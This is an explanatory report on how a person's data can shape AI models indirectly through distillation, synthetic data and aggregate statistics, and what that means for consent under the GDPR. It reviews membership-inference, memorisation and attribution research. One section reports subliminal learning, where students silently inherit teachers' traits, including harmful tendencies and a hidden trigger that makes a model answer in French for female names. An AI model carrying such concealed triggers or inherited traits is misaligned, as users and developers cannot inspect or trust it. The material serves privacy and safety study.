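# Consent when a person's data shapes an AI model only indirectly

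## Three ways a person can shape a model that never saw their data

Developers train AI models on large collections of text, images and records, much of it by or about people who have never heard of the project. Consent, a person's agreement to the use of their data, is one of the main ways data protection law gives those people a say. In the simplest case, direct training, a developer trains a model on a dataset that contains the person's own data. But developers also build models from the outputs of earlier models, from artificial data and from published statistics, so a person can affect a model whose training data contains nothing of theirs. When a person has only this indirect influence, it is less clear what they would be agreeing to or refusing.

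In this invented example, Ana has a rare illness and has written about it for years on a public patient forum. A company copied the forum, including her posts, and trained a language model, Model A, on it. Model A then wrote 100,000 invented patient questions with answers, and a developer trained Model B on those. Model C was trained on a table the forum publishes, which shows how many members report each symptom. Another developer trained Model D to match Model A's answers to general questions, such as how to read a blood test or how to write to an insurer. The training data for B, C and D did not include Ana's posts. All three are derived models, meaning models trained on synthetic data, aggregate statistics or another model's outputs.

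### What training changes

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Duffourc, Gerke and Kollnig, in an article on generative AI and privacy law, give the example of a primitive model that uses only one word. Given "How", it predicts "are", because the two often go together. Modern models use far longer passages, and their behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training.

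It does so in small steps. Suppose Ana once wrote, "By evening my fingers feel frozen." The training program feeds the model the first five words and compares its prediction with the word she used. If the model gave "frozen" a probability of 0.02, the loss, which measures the error, is the negative logarithm of that figure, about 3.9. The program works out for each weight whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would lower the loss, and then moves every weight a tiny distance in the better direction:

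new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

If the probability of "frozen" later rose to 0.2, the loss on that word would fall to about 1.6.

The program repeats this across a huge amount of other people's text, always adjusting the same weights. The effect of Ana's sentence mixes with those of all the other text, and in general nobody can identify which weights hold it. If the company later deleted its copy of the forum, Model A would work exactly as before. Some passages affect the weights distinctly enough that someone can reproduce or detect them, which is known as memorisation.

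### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. To make Model D, the developer writes a list of general questions, runs each one through Model A and records the answers. The record may be only text, but a developer with full access to the teacher can also save the probabilities it assigned to possible tokens at each step, which carry more information.

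Suppose an answer begins "A second test can rule out a", and Model A, the teacher, gives 0.5 to "false", 0.3 to "lab" and the remaining 0.2 to other tokens. Training on the text alone pushes the student towards whichever word appeared in it, while training on the probabilities pushes the student towards the whole spread. A common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum, over all candidate tokens, of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability and the student's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every token.

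Ana's posts can affect Model D even if none of the questions mention her illness. Her posts changed Model A's weights, which produce its answers about blood tests and insurers, and training makes Model D's answers more like those.

*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues, 2026) describes three small models produced in this way from Apertus 8B, an openly documented language model with about eight billion parameters. The researchers ran roughly 1.7 trillion tokens of text through the teacher and saved the 256 most probable next tokens at each position, which filled about 1.5 petabytes of disk. The students' loss gave 90 per cent of its weight to the divergence from the teacher and 10 per cent to the real next token. The process used less than 12 per cent of the computing that the teacher's own training had taken. Unlike Model D, which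 gets only Model A's answers, these students processed real documents, the same ones the teacher had trained on in the last phase of its training.

Distillation can also use artificial questions. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Google Research and Google DeepMind, 2026) lists 33,882 synthetic health queries, alongside real patients' scans, among the examples used to distill teacher models into a small medical model.

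A developer can distill a teacher model without its owner's cooperation. Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) that Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own models.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is data that a model or procedure produces to stand in for data collected from people. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, compare it to a drawing of a generic face rather than a photograph of a real person, because it resembles real data but corresponds to no particular individual. Synthetic data overlaps with distillation, since text from a teacher model can serve both purposes. Such text counts as synthetic data when it is used in place of collected data.

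To make training data for Model B, the developer prompts Model A 100,000 times, with varied instructions, to write a question that a patient might send and an answer to it. The prompts contain no forum posts, so whatever Model A writes about numb fingers or late diagnoses comes from its weights. The developer may then filter out poor or repetitive items, and Model B is trained on the rest in the ordinary way.

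*MedPsy* (Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues, November 2026) comes close to this. It describes two medical language models small enough to run on phones and laptops. To make training material, a language model wrote four multiple-choice questions for each page in a collection of health-related web pages. It was told to ignore the page's details and use it "only as inspiration for topics". The team kept the questions and answer options, and a much larger medical model wrote a new, reasoned answer to each question. Together with questions from an existing synthetic collection, this produced about 10 million rows of training material, about 2.1 million of which began with the health pages. If Ana's forum had been among those pages, one of her posts could have suggested a topic without being kept in the record.

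MedPsy is not a pure case of indirect influence, because a person's data could also have reached it directly. The team started from existing Qwen3 models, which had already been trained, possibly on that person's data. The invented case leaves out this direct path for Model B.

Other developers stay closer to the original document by asking a model to rewrite it. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German-first language model for phones, for which another model rewrote about 84 billion tokens of web text as some 73 billion tokens in the style of textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs. Each synthetic document is based on a real one. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduces FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens of rephrased web pages. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) write in *NeMo Data Designer* that rephrased and augmented web text usually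 contributes tens of billions to trillions of tokens to a model's initial training, and later training stages also draw heavily on synthetic instructions and reasoning.

### Aggregate statistics

Aggregate statistics are figures about groups, such as counts and averages, that contain no individual records. The forum's table might have a row for Ana's illness showing 40 members, 13 of whom, including Ana, report numb hands. The row doesn't contain her name or anything she wrote, but without her it would show 39 members and 12 reports of numb hands.

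A developer can turn such a table into training data by writing it out in sentences, such as "About a third of members with this illness report numb hands." The developer can also fit a statistical model to the figures and use it to generate artificial patients, roughly 13 in 40 of whom have numb hands. A language model can then write a history for each patient.

NVIDIA, the chipmaker, does something similar with whole populations. Its paper *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes how the company uses census tables, administrative records and public surveys to build a statistical model of how age, education, occupation, marital status and place of residence occur together. NVIDIA samples from this model to create fictional people whose attributes fit one another. Drawing each attribute separately would produce impossible combinations, such as a three-year-old surgeon. The company then adds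 scores for five personality traits, and language models write up each record, including a sentence on the invented person's health conditions and behaviour as a patient.

The US collection has six million such personas. NVIDIA has used them to train its Nemotron 3 Super model, for instance to give simulated users an identity in practice conversations and to vary the requests that the model should refuse. Greco and colleagues count ten regional collections, covering regions with about 2.4 billion people. Someone who once filled in a census form can therefore contribute indirectly to a language model's training data, as one person counted in a table.

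Statistics can also guide the choice of synthetic texts. In 2025 Apple described a system in which a language model first writes many artificial emails. Apple sends numerical summaries of these to some of the devices whose owners have opted in to sharing analytics. Each device finds the summary closest to a sample of its owner's recent emails and returns a signal. Random noise hides individual choices and provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. Apple learns only which artificial emails are selected most often across all devices, and can then generate training or test data from those. Unlike Ana, who was never asked about the table, these device owners agreed to take part.

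### What Ana might ask

Ana could want to know whether Model B contains anything of hers, which is a question about content. Its answers might include her phrase about frozen fingers, a combination of symptoms and dates that only she ever described, or nothing recognisable at all. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that distillation can amount to training indirectly on the teacher's training data, because models repeat parts of that data in their output. Experiments can measure how much of it reaches the new model.

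She could also ask whether her posts made a difference. Her counterfactual influence is the difference between the actual Model B and the one that would exist if the company had left her posts out of Model A's training and everyone had then repeated the later steps. This influence doesn't always go together with content. If a dozen other members wrote about frozen fingers, Model B may well contain the description, but it would have contained it without her posts too. Her posts might also shift Model D's weights by a small amount and leave nothing there that anyone could recognise as hers.

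A legal or ethical rule could make the need for her permission depend on what is in the derived model, how her posts affected it, or what someone originally did with them. Whitney and Norman warned in 2024 that using synthetic data risks circumventing consent.

### The legal terms

Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the data subject. A person can be identified indirectly, for example through a location or a set of physical and social traits, so a post under a nickname may be personal data. Ana is the data subject of her forum posts. Whether B, C or D holds personal data about her depends on the legal test of anonymity.

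A controller is the party that decides why and how to process personal data. The forum is a controller for the posts it hosts, and the company that copied them to train Model A became one too.

Under the GDPR, a controller needs a legal ground to process personal data, and consent is one. Consent is valid only if the person gives it freely, for a specific use, knowing what they are agreeing to, and shows their agreement clearly, so silence does not count. The person may withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful.

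A controller that relies on legitimate interest does not need consent. But it must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the interests and rights of the person concerned. For health data like Ana's, Article 9 requires a further condition, such as her explicit consent or her having manifestly made the information public herself.

People have a right to object when a controller relies on legitimate interest to process their data. If a person objects for reasons arising from their situation, the controller must stop processing the data unless it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims.

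The right to erasure lets a person require a controller to delete their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when they have withdrawn consent and no other legal ground for processing remains, when they have successfully objected to the processing, or when the processing was unlawful. Exceptions include freedom of expression and some scientific research.

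## What survives distillation and synthetic data

How much say Ana could have over Models B and D depends partly on what reached them from Model A. It might be a record, meaning her own words or facts about her, such as the year of her diagnosis. It might be a trait, meaning a tendency in Model A's behaviour that passes to another model through text that doesn't visibly show it. If Model A has picked up many forum members' distrust of a certain drug, for example, Model D might acquire that distrust from answers about insurance letters. Or it might be a general pattern that many people's data supports, such as patients often describing numb hands as cold.

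Each case raises a different problem for consent. If a record survives, users of Model B may be able to read or detect something that Ana never agreed to show them. Informed consent to a trait is hard to give because neither she nor the developer can find the trait by reading the training data. A pattern would usually be there without her data, so it is unclear why anyone should need her permission in particular.

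### How researchers look for a record

The most direct test is to give a model the start of a text and see whether it produces the rest. Membership inference, which tries to work out whether a given person's data went into a model or dataset, can pick up traces too faint for that test. It usually relies on a model's loss, which tends to be lower on text from its training data. Some sentences are easy to predict anyway, so the better tests also use reference models that never trained on the record. A positive result could harm Ana even if nobody recovers a word of her posts, because it would link her to a forum for people with a rare illness.

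Researchers often report the AUC of a test for whether data was used in training, which is the probability that the test ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC is an average, it can be close to 0.5 even when a few people's data is very easy to detect. Stricter studies therefore report the share of members the test finds while wrongly flagging only, say, 0.1 per cent of non-members. Random guessing would find 0.1 per cent of members at that setting.

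### Models trained on artificial images

Developers sometimes present synthetic data as a way to protect the people behind the original data. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, tested this claim on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They gave 500 of the 50,000 training pictures wrong labels and used them as test records. Models tend to memorise mislabelled pictures strongly, so these records stand in for the most exposed people in a dataset. For each method, they trained 32 models and included each test picture in the private data of 16. They then ran the membership test using only the final model, not the synthetic pictures it was trained on.

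They examined four methods:

- Coreset selection picks an informative subset of the private pictures, here 20,000, and trains on those. This is really direct training on a smaller dataset, although the paper groups it with the synthetic methods.
- Dataset distillation builds a small set of artificial pictures and adjusts them until a network trained on them behaves much like one trained on the originals.
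- Data-free knowledge distillation uses a teacher trained on the private pictures. A generator produces pictures to suit the teacher, and a student learns to match the teacher's responses to them. This is the closest of the four to Model D.
- The diffusion method fine-tunes an image generator, which means training it further, on the private pictures. Generated pictures then replace all the originals, much as Model A's text stands in for the forum in Model B's training.

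For comparison, the researchers also trained models on the private pictures with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the result.

| Training method | Accuracy on new pictures | Test records detected at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 100% |
| Coreset selection | 92.57% | 72.94% |
| Data-free knowledge distillation | 92.09% | 43.38% |
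| Diffusion, reworking private pictures | 82.64% | 12.65% |
| Dataset distillation, starting from outside pictures | 80.42% | 0.18% |
| Differential privacy, higher accuracy | 90.36% | 9.31% |
| Differential privacy, lower accuracy | 83.26% | 0.40% |

Data-free distillation exposed 43 per cent of the test records, even though the student model never trained on a private picture. A generated picture could look nothing like an original and still produce almost the same response from the teacher model, including the same wrong label, and the student learned that response. A developer therefore can't prove that a person's data has left no trace by showing that the synthetic data looks different.

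Other versions leaked almost nothing. With one dataset distillation technique, the test detected 18 per cent of the records when distillation started from private pictures, and about 0.2 per cent when it started from outside pictures or random noise. Even with the private start, almost all the leakage came from the pictures used as starting points. The test found 89 per cent of those and 0.16 per cent of the rest. For the diffusion method, the test's detection rate was also close to the guessing rate when the generator worked from text descriptions instead of reworking each private picture.

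However, a low score on a membership test doesn't always mean the private data is protected. Another dataset distillation technique scored only 1.5 per cent when it started from private images, yet the artificial images it produced visibly resembled them.

Differential privacy did better than most of these methods at similar accuracy. The less accurate of the two private models exposed 0.40 per cent of the test records, compared with 12.65 per cent for the diffusion method, and used a tiny fraction of that method's computing. Dataset distillation from outside pictures leaked even less, but it was less accurate and took about 40 times as long as ordinary training. Zhao and Zhang conclude that none of the four methods offers a better balance than differential privacy.

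These figures describe a worst case for small pictures with deliberately wrong labels. A forum post in a language model may fare quite differently.

### Synthetic text

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested a process much like the one behind Model B. They planted test records, known as canaries, in a dataset of film reviews or news articles, repeating each one 12 times in the main comparison. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on this data and had it write an artificial dataset of the same size. An attacker who saw only the artificial text had to work out which canaries the model had trained on.

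The most successful attack relied on how often pairs of words occurred together. For canaries that resembled the ordinary text, it reached an AUC of 0.74 on the reviews and 0.68 on the news. An attacker with access to the model reached 0.91 and 0.99. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data for the artificial text to expose it as much as the model did. Ana's posts might appear only once each, so their traces in Model A's writing would probably be much fainter than a canary's.

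The artificial reviews contained very little copied text. In one test with 50-word canaries, they included on average 4.9 of a canary's four-word sequences if the model had trained on it, and 4.1 if it had not. For eight-word sequences, the average was 0.1 either way. The attack relied on slight shifts in word frequencies, from which a reader of the artificial text could not learn Ana's story.

As the researchers made the canaries less predictable, the model memorised them better, but the AUC for detecting them from the artificial text fell towards 0.5, which is chance. In the image experiments, by contrast, odd records were the most exposed. A model prompted for an ordinary film review seldom produces strange text, even when it has memorised some. On the reviews, the most exposed canaries began with 30 ordinary words and then became unusual, with an AUC of 0.76. By analogy, a forum post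 that opened like many others and then gave a rare detail could be more exposed than one that was odd throughout.

If Model B's only link to Ana's posts is the artificial text it trained on, it can't reveal more about them than that text does.

Barbero and colleagues found much closer copying in another setting. They prompted OLMo 2, an open model with published training data, using only the markers that open a conversation, and generated a million samples. Some were almost identical to examples from the late stage of training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. One sample repeated a maths problem with the same question, working and answer, and only the wrong answer choices had changed. That pair scored 0.70 out of 1 when compared by characters and 0.99 when compared by meaning. The researchers conservatively estimate that matching characters would undercount such copies at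 least tenfold. A search of Model A's output for Ana's exact sentences could likewise miss a close paraphrase.

The team then trained a smaller model on about 930,000 of these samples. On most of eight benchmarks, it scored close to a model trained on the original examples, but it was clearly worse at following detailed instructions (0.50 against 0.66). The benchmarks measured its skills, not whether it had kept particular examples. The original data was also mostly curated questions and answers, not personal posts. The model that produced the samples was more likely to reproduce an example if similar ones had appeared earlier in its training, so a phrase that recurs across a forum would be more likely to survive than a detail Ana mentioned once.

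### Distilled language models

Model D's developer asks Model A general questions and never handles the forum data. Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) recreated this kind of separation in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* by splitting 11,000 instructions and answers into two separate halves. They trained a teacher model on one half. Smaller student models then learned from the teacher using only the other half or text generated from it. The researchers ran seven membership tests on students trained with six distillation techniques to see whether the tests could detect the half used only to train the teacher.

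All six techniques leaked some information. The highest AUC was 0.83, but the average was 0.61 for the largest student in the GPT-2 family and 0.58 for the smallest. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the tests found on average between 6.4 and 7.4 per cent of the teacher's records in the GPT-2 students, where guessing would find 5 per cent. For most people in the teacher's data, this is very weak evidence that their records were used.

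The tests were best at detecting examples of creative writing, brainstorming and general questions, but the student models most often reproduced text from classification tasks and questions answered from a supplied passage. Ana's posts are probably closer to creative writing, so testing a student might show that they were in the teacher's data even if the student couldn't reproduce them.

These were small and mostly old models, and their teachers were very easy to attack. In 19 of 21 tests on the teachers, the AUC was between 0.86 and 0.98. Each teacher was fine-tuned on only about 5,500 examples. A large model trained on a forum post once among trillions of tokens may retain less of it, and pass on less.

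Exact reproduction seems to be rare. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, gave models the first 50 tokens of a million web passages and counted how often they produced the next 50 exactly. A teacher with 12 billion parameters reproduced 0.33 per cent of the passages. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on the passages in the ordinary way, reproduced 0.17 per cent, and a student of the same size reproduced 0.07 per cent. The student reproduced only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary small model had not.

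This student trained directly on the same passages as its teacher, but it still memorised less than half as much as the ordinary small model. The researchers' explanation is that ordinary training forces a model to favour the actual next word even when it has no good basis for predicting it, whereas a student that matches the teacher's probabilities can remain uncertain.

In another version, the student trained on continuations that the teacher wrote from the opening of each passage. The number of passages inherited only from the teacher rose from 18 to 50 out of a million. The teacher and the ordinary small model had both memorised about 90% or more of the text that either student reproduced. These passages tend to be repetitive and easy to predict, unlike an account of a rare illness.

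Studies disagree on whether students inherit what their teachers have memorised. Borkar and colleagues cite a 2025 machine translation study by Dankers and Raunak in which students usually did. The choice of test also matters. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher, which may have access to a confidential record, supplies probabilities for each next token. In *Leaky Students* (2026), Lu, Patterson and colleagues found that these students can reveal which records the teacher consulted, even when the loss on a fixed reference answer gives little sign of it. They tested for this by having the student write new answers and comparing its probabilities with those of reference models.

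It is hard to know how far any of this applies to the largest commercial models. To check a membership test, researchers need to know what was and was not in the training data, and companies seldom publish that.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model can pass a preference to another model through lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning. The procedure, which van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe and repeat, goes as follows:

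1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as owls.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student starts as a copy of the same base model, without the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal and compare its answers with those of a control student, which trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction.

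Cloud and colleagues found that a student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a favourite animal named that animal more often than a control did. They also found the effect when the teacher generated computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when it had harmful tendencies instead of a favourite animal.

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the basic result and extended it to politicians. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the student mentioned Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. A classifier they trained to distinguish ordinary numbers from those of a teacher with a preference for pandas did hardly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53. A developer who inspected such data for hidden preferences would probably not find them.

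But the effect was uneven. It was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves. For certain animals, including elephants, dogs and tigers, some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal after training on numbers from a teacher that favored it. Ministral 8B, a model from another developer, showed almost no effect.

A teacher model generally passes a trait to a student through unrelated data only if the two share a starting point. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then fine-tuned a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. When both came from the same base model, the student's accuracy at counting rose from 27 to 44 per cent. A student from a different base model reached 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control.

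*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for how a student model can pick up a preference from random numbers written by its teacher. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, in a particular direction. This shift slightly changes even the random numbers that the teacher writes. A student with the same base model can match those changes by learning a similar shift, and the preference for cats comes with it. The numbers don't have this effect on a different model because the same preference corresponds to another direction there. When the researchers cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared.

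Model D is therefore at risk of picking up a hidden trait mainly if its developer built it from the same base model as Model A, or perhaps from a close relative. Many developers distill between unrelated models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested only shared base models and acknowledges that transfer between different base models would be closer to practical distillation.

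The training method may matter as much as the base model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when given the same general instructions as in training and in 13 per cent when given none, compared with 9 per cent for the untrained model. The team found no effect in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which doesn't disclose its method, so the open-model experiments can't settle how common the effect is elsewhere.

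More complicated behaviour can pass in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and then trained students on its number sequences. The students answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and for none with male names. These students learned from the teacher's full probabilities; a student trained on only the written numbers needed 50 times as much data for a weaker effect. The researchers say their results prove that such transfer is possible, but leave open how much it matters in commercial distillation.

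In these experiments, researchers deliberately gave the teacher the trait. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions that biases which arise naturally may transfer differently. One example would be a distrust of some drug that Model A absorbed from thousands of forum posts. None of these studies traces a trait back to one person's writing. If the distrust did pass to Model D, removing names and health details from the training text would not stop it. The forum's members could hardly have given informed consent to this, because nobody would have known the distrust existed.

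### Patterns that many people share

Developers use distillation and synthetic data to pass on general patterns, and they often succeed. In Zhao and Zhang's experiment, the student model that never trained on a private picture classified 92 per cent of new pictures correctly, compared with 95 per cent for a model trained in the ordinary way.

Borkar and colleagues' results show that a student model can keep much of what its teacher learned about patterns while reproducing far fewer individual records. In the OLMo-2 family, the teacher reproduced 8.9 per cent of the test passages and the student only 0.09 per cent, yet the student kept almost nine tenths of the teacher's advantage over an ordinary small model in predicting new text. The paper reports that students kept 78 per cent of this advantage overall, but its reported losses imply that the share varied widely between families. It was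 about four fifths in the Qwen-3 family and only about a sixth in the Pythia family, the source of the 18 inherited passages.

The film-review canaries show the same thing from the writer's side. The model's artificial reviews contained on average 29.6 of a canary's two-word sequences when it had trained on that canary, and 28 when it had not. Almost all of the overlap came from the way people generally write about films. Similarly, if one of Ana's phrases appeared in Model B's answers, it could just as easily have come from other patients.

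That reasoning is weaker for a rare illness. If 40 forum members supplied nearly everything Model A learned about Ana's condition, each of them may have noticeably affected the pattern. If only Ana reported a certain combination of symptoms, the pattern is her record. The language-model experiments used film reviews, news, general web text and everyday instructions, so they offer little evidence about patterns that come from so few people.

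## Attribution: measuring one person's influence through a chain of models

To measure Ana's counterfactual influence on Model A directly, the company would have to retrain the model without her posts and compare the two versions. Doing this for every contributor to a large model would cost far too much, so researchers estimate the difference in other ways. The term "attribution" covers both these estimates and the practice of crediting people based on them.

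### Leaving one person out

The comparison needs something to measure, such as the probability that the model gives to correct answers about Ana's illness. If D is the full training data, then:

influence of Ana = result after training on D − result after training on D without her posts

Her posts might affect the model's answers about her illness a lot and hardly affect the letters it writes to an insurer. She therefore has a separate influence on each thing the model does.

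For Model B, the comparison has to start with Model A's training and repeat every later step, because Model B's own training text contains nothing of hers to delete. The EDPB, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, also uses a leave-one-out comparison, which the next section explains.

Influence can pass through such a chain undiminished. Suppose the teacher is just a straight line through the origin, fitted to the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and Ana's point (3, 9). The slope with the smallest squared error is the sum of x times y divided by the sum of x squared:

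(1×2 + 2×4 + 3×9) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 37/14, or about 2.64

Without Ana's point the slope is 10/5, or 2. Her influence on the slope is therefore 9/14, about 0.64.

Another developer asks the teacher for its answers at x = 10, 20 and 30, and gets about 26.4, 52.9 and 79.3. These points lie exactly on the teacher's line, so a student fitted to them also has a slope of 37/14. Without Ana, the teacher would have answered 20, 40 and 60, and the student's slope would have been 2. Her point therefore changes the student's slope as much as it changed the teacher's, although it isn't in the student's training data. No one could work out from the student that her point was (3, 9), because many other sets of points give the same slope.

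### Estimating influence without retraining

An influence function predicts the effect of removing Ana's data from the effect of counting it very slightly less. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each training example a weight w, which is 1 when the example counts fully and 0 when it is absent. The influence function is the rate at which the result changes with w, measured at w = 1. Extending that rate in a straight line to w = 0 gives the estimate:

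result without the example ≈ result with it − rate of change at w = 1

In the line example, the slope with weight w on Ana's point is (10 + 27w) / (5 + 9w). Its rate of change at w = 1 is 45/196, about 0.23. The influence function therefore predicts a slope of 2.41 without her point, but the true slope is 2.

The estimate is too low because Ana's point strongly affects the fitted line. Statisticians call this effect leverage, and here it equals her share of the sum of squares, 9/14. Dividing the estimate, 45/196, by 1 − 9/14 gives the exact answer, 9/14. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar correction for image generators but leaves it out because it barely changed the ranking of the training images. One picture among many thousands usually has little leverage, but a patient who supplied much of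 what a model learned about a rare illness could have a lot. Shortcuts that work well for most people might therefore underestimate Ana's influence.

For a neural network, an influence function also has to account for how millions or billions of weights interact. TRAK, a method from 2023, simplifies this. For each training example, it computes a gradient, a list of how a slight change in each weight would change the output. It compresses these lists at random into much shorter ones, treats the network as a simple regression model built on them, and estimates how that model would shift if an example were absent. It averages the estimates over several trained models to reduce noise. EK-FAC, another common method, models the interactions between weights in more detail.

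MAGIC calculates the influence function exactly by working backwards through every step of training. This takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it must be repeated for each output that someone wants to explain. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) builds on MAGIC with a method intended to recover the influences on many outputs at once.

Leave-one-out figures need not add up to the whole, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to share out credit. In the line example, Ana's influence on the slope is 0.64, and those of the other two points are −0.05 and −0.26. The three sum to 0.34, but the slope is 2.64.

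The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the whole amount. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time, in random order, and that a developer trains a new model after each arrival. A person's Shapley value is the average change when they join:

φ(i) = sum, over every group S without i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of contributors, |S| is the number of people in the group S, and v(S) is the value of a model trained on that group's data. The fraction is the probability that exactly the people in S arrive before i. If v is the slope of the line, and zero when there is no data, Ana's Shapley value is 1.48 and the other two points have values of 0.63 and 0.53. The three values add up to 2.64.

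The slope is an arbitrary measure of value, and a developer would more likely use accuracy or revenue, which could produce quite different shares. The calculation also grows very quickly with the number of people. An exact answer for the 40 forum members with Ana's illness would require a model for each of more than a trillion possible groups. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) credits Ghorbani and Zou with introducing Data Shapley in 2019, and describes a later version, In-Run Data Shapley, that approximates the values from gradients with little computation.

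### What happens to influence between models

Developers usually train a student language model on text sampled from its teacher, so the student's training data depends partly on chance. Suppose that Model A, the teacher, would describe a certain symptom in an average of one in every 100,000 items without Ana's posts, and two in every 100,000 with them. In a batch of 100,000 items, there is about a 14 per cent chance that the description never appears even with her posts, and about a 63 per cent chance that it appears at least once without them. A single batch is therefore very weak evidence of her influence.

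Mixing in data from other sources dilutes a person's influence. If the student line also trains on three points from another source, at the same values of x but with a slope of 2, its slope comes to 2.32 and Ana's influence is halved.

Filtering can stop a person's influence altogether. Suppose the developer discards every answer that is more than 25 per cent away from a trusted line with a slope of 2. The teacher's answers are all 32 per cent too high, so the filter removes all of them, but a limit of 35 per cent would keep them all.

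A filter can also spread one person's influence to unrelated material. *Imprinting* (2026) tested several versions of a teacher model on science and reasoning questions and kept a question only if every version answered it correctly at least once. If even one version never answered a question correctly, the question was left out of every student's training data. Similarly, Ana's posts could slightly change which of Model A's answers pass a quality check, including answers unrelated to her illness.

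Most attribution methods assume one training run on a fixed dataset, so they fit a chain of models poorly. Applied to Model B, such a method could estimate which artificial questions mattered most, but not how those questions would have differed without Ana's data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which a learner's behaviour affects the data it receives later. Removing one early example then changes the later data too, and a calculation based only on the recorded data misses that part of the example's influence.

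A chain can also make the influence of individual items harder to detect while the influence of the whole collection remains detectable. *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that distilled image generators showed no detectable memorization of individual pictures from the teacher's training data. As a group, however, their outputs were closer to those pictures than to comparable pictures outside the teacher's training data. A similar test on Model D might detect the forum's influence but not Ana's.

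### How well the estimates match real retraining

Researchers usually test an attribution method by training many models on different random parts of the data and comparing the results with the method's predictions. They report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the models in exactly the right order and about 0 if they are no better than guessing.

MAGIC does very well on this test. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 per cent of an image classifier's training pictures, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual results, compared with 0.25 for older methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate as the researchers removed more data.

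These results come from a test in which the researchers fixed every random choice in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so that only the data changed. They also removed examples only from Gemma's fine-tuning, so the test does not measure the influence of the much larger body of text the model had learned from earlier.

Removing 1 per cent of the data is also different from removing one person's. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small and old language model, on 1,024 passages, then retrained it with 50 of the passages removed one at a time. Repeating this with 50 random seeds took 2,550 training runs in total. The LoRIF method's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 for a rival method. The scores are clearly informative, but they would often put two contributors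 in the wrong order. Each passage was also about a thousandth of the data, a far larger share than Ana's posts would be of a modern model's training data.

Attribution is difficult partly because training the same model twice on the same data gives different results. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared this variation with the variation caused by training on different random subsets. For an image classifier, the variance between repeated runs was 3.43 times the variance due to the data. For two language models, the figures were 0.19 and 0.39. The subsets differed in many examples, and one person's posts would normally have a much smaller effect.

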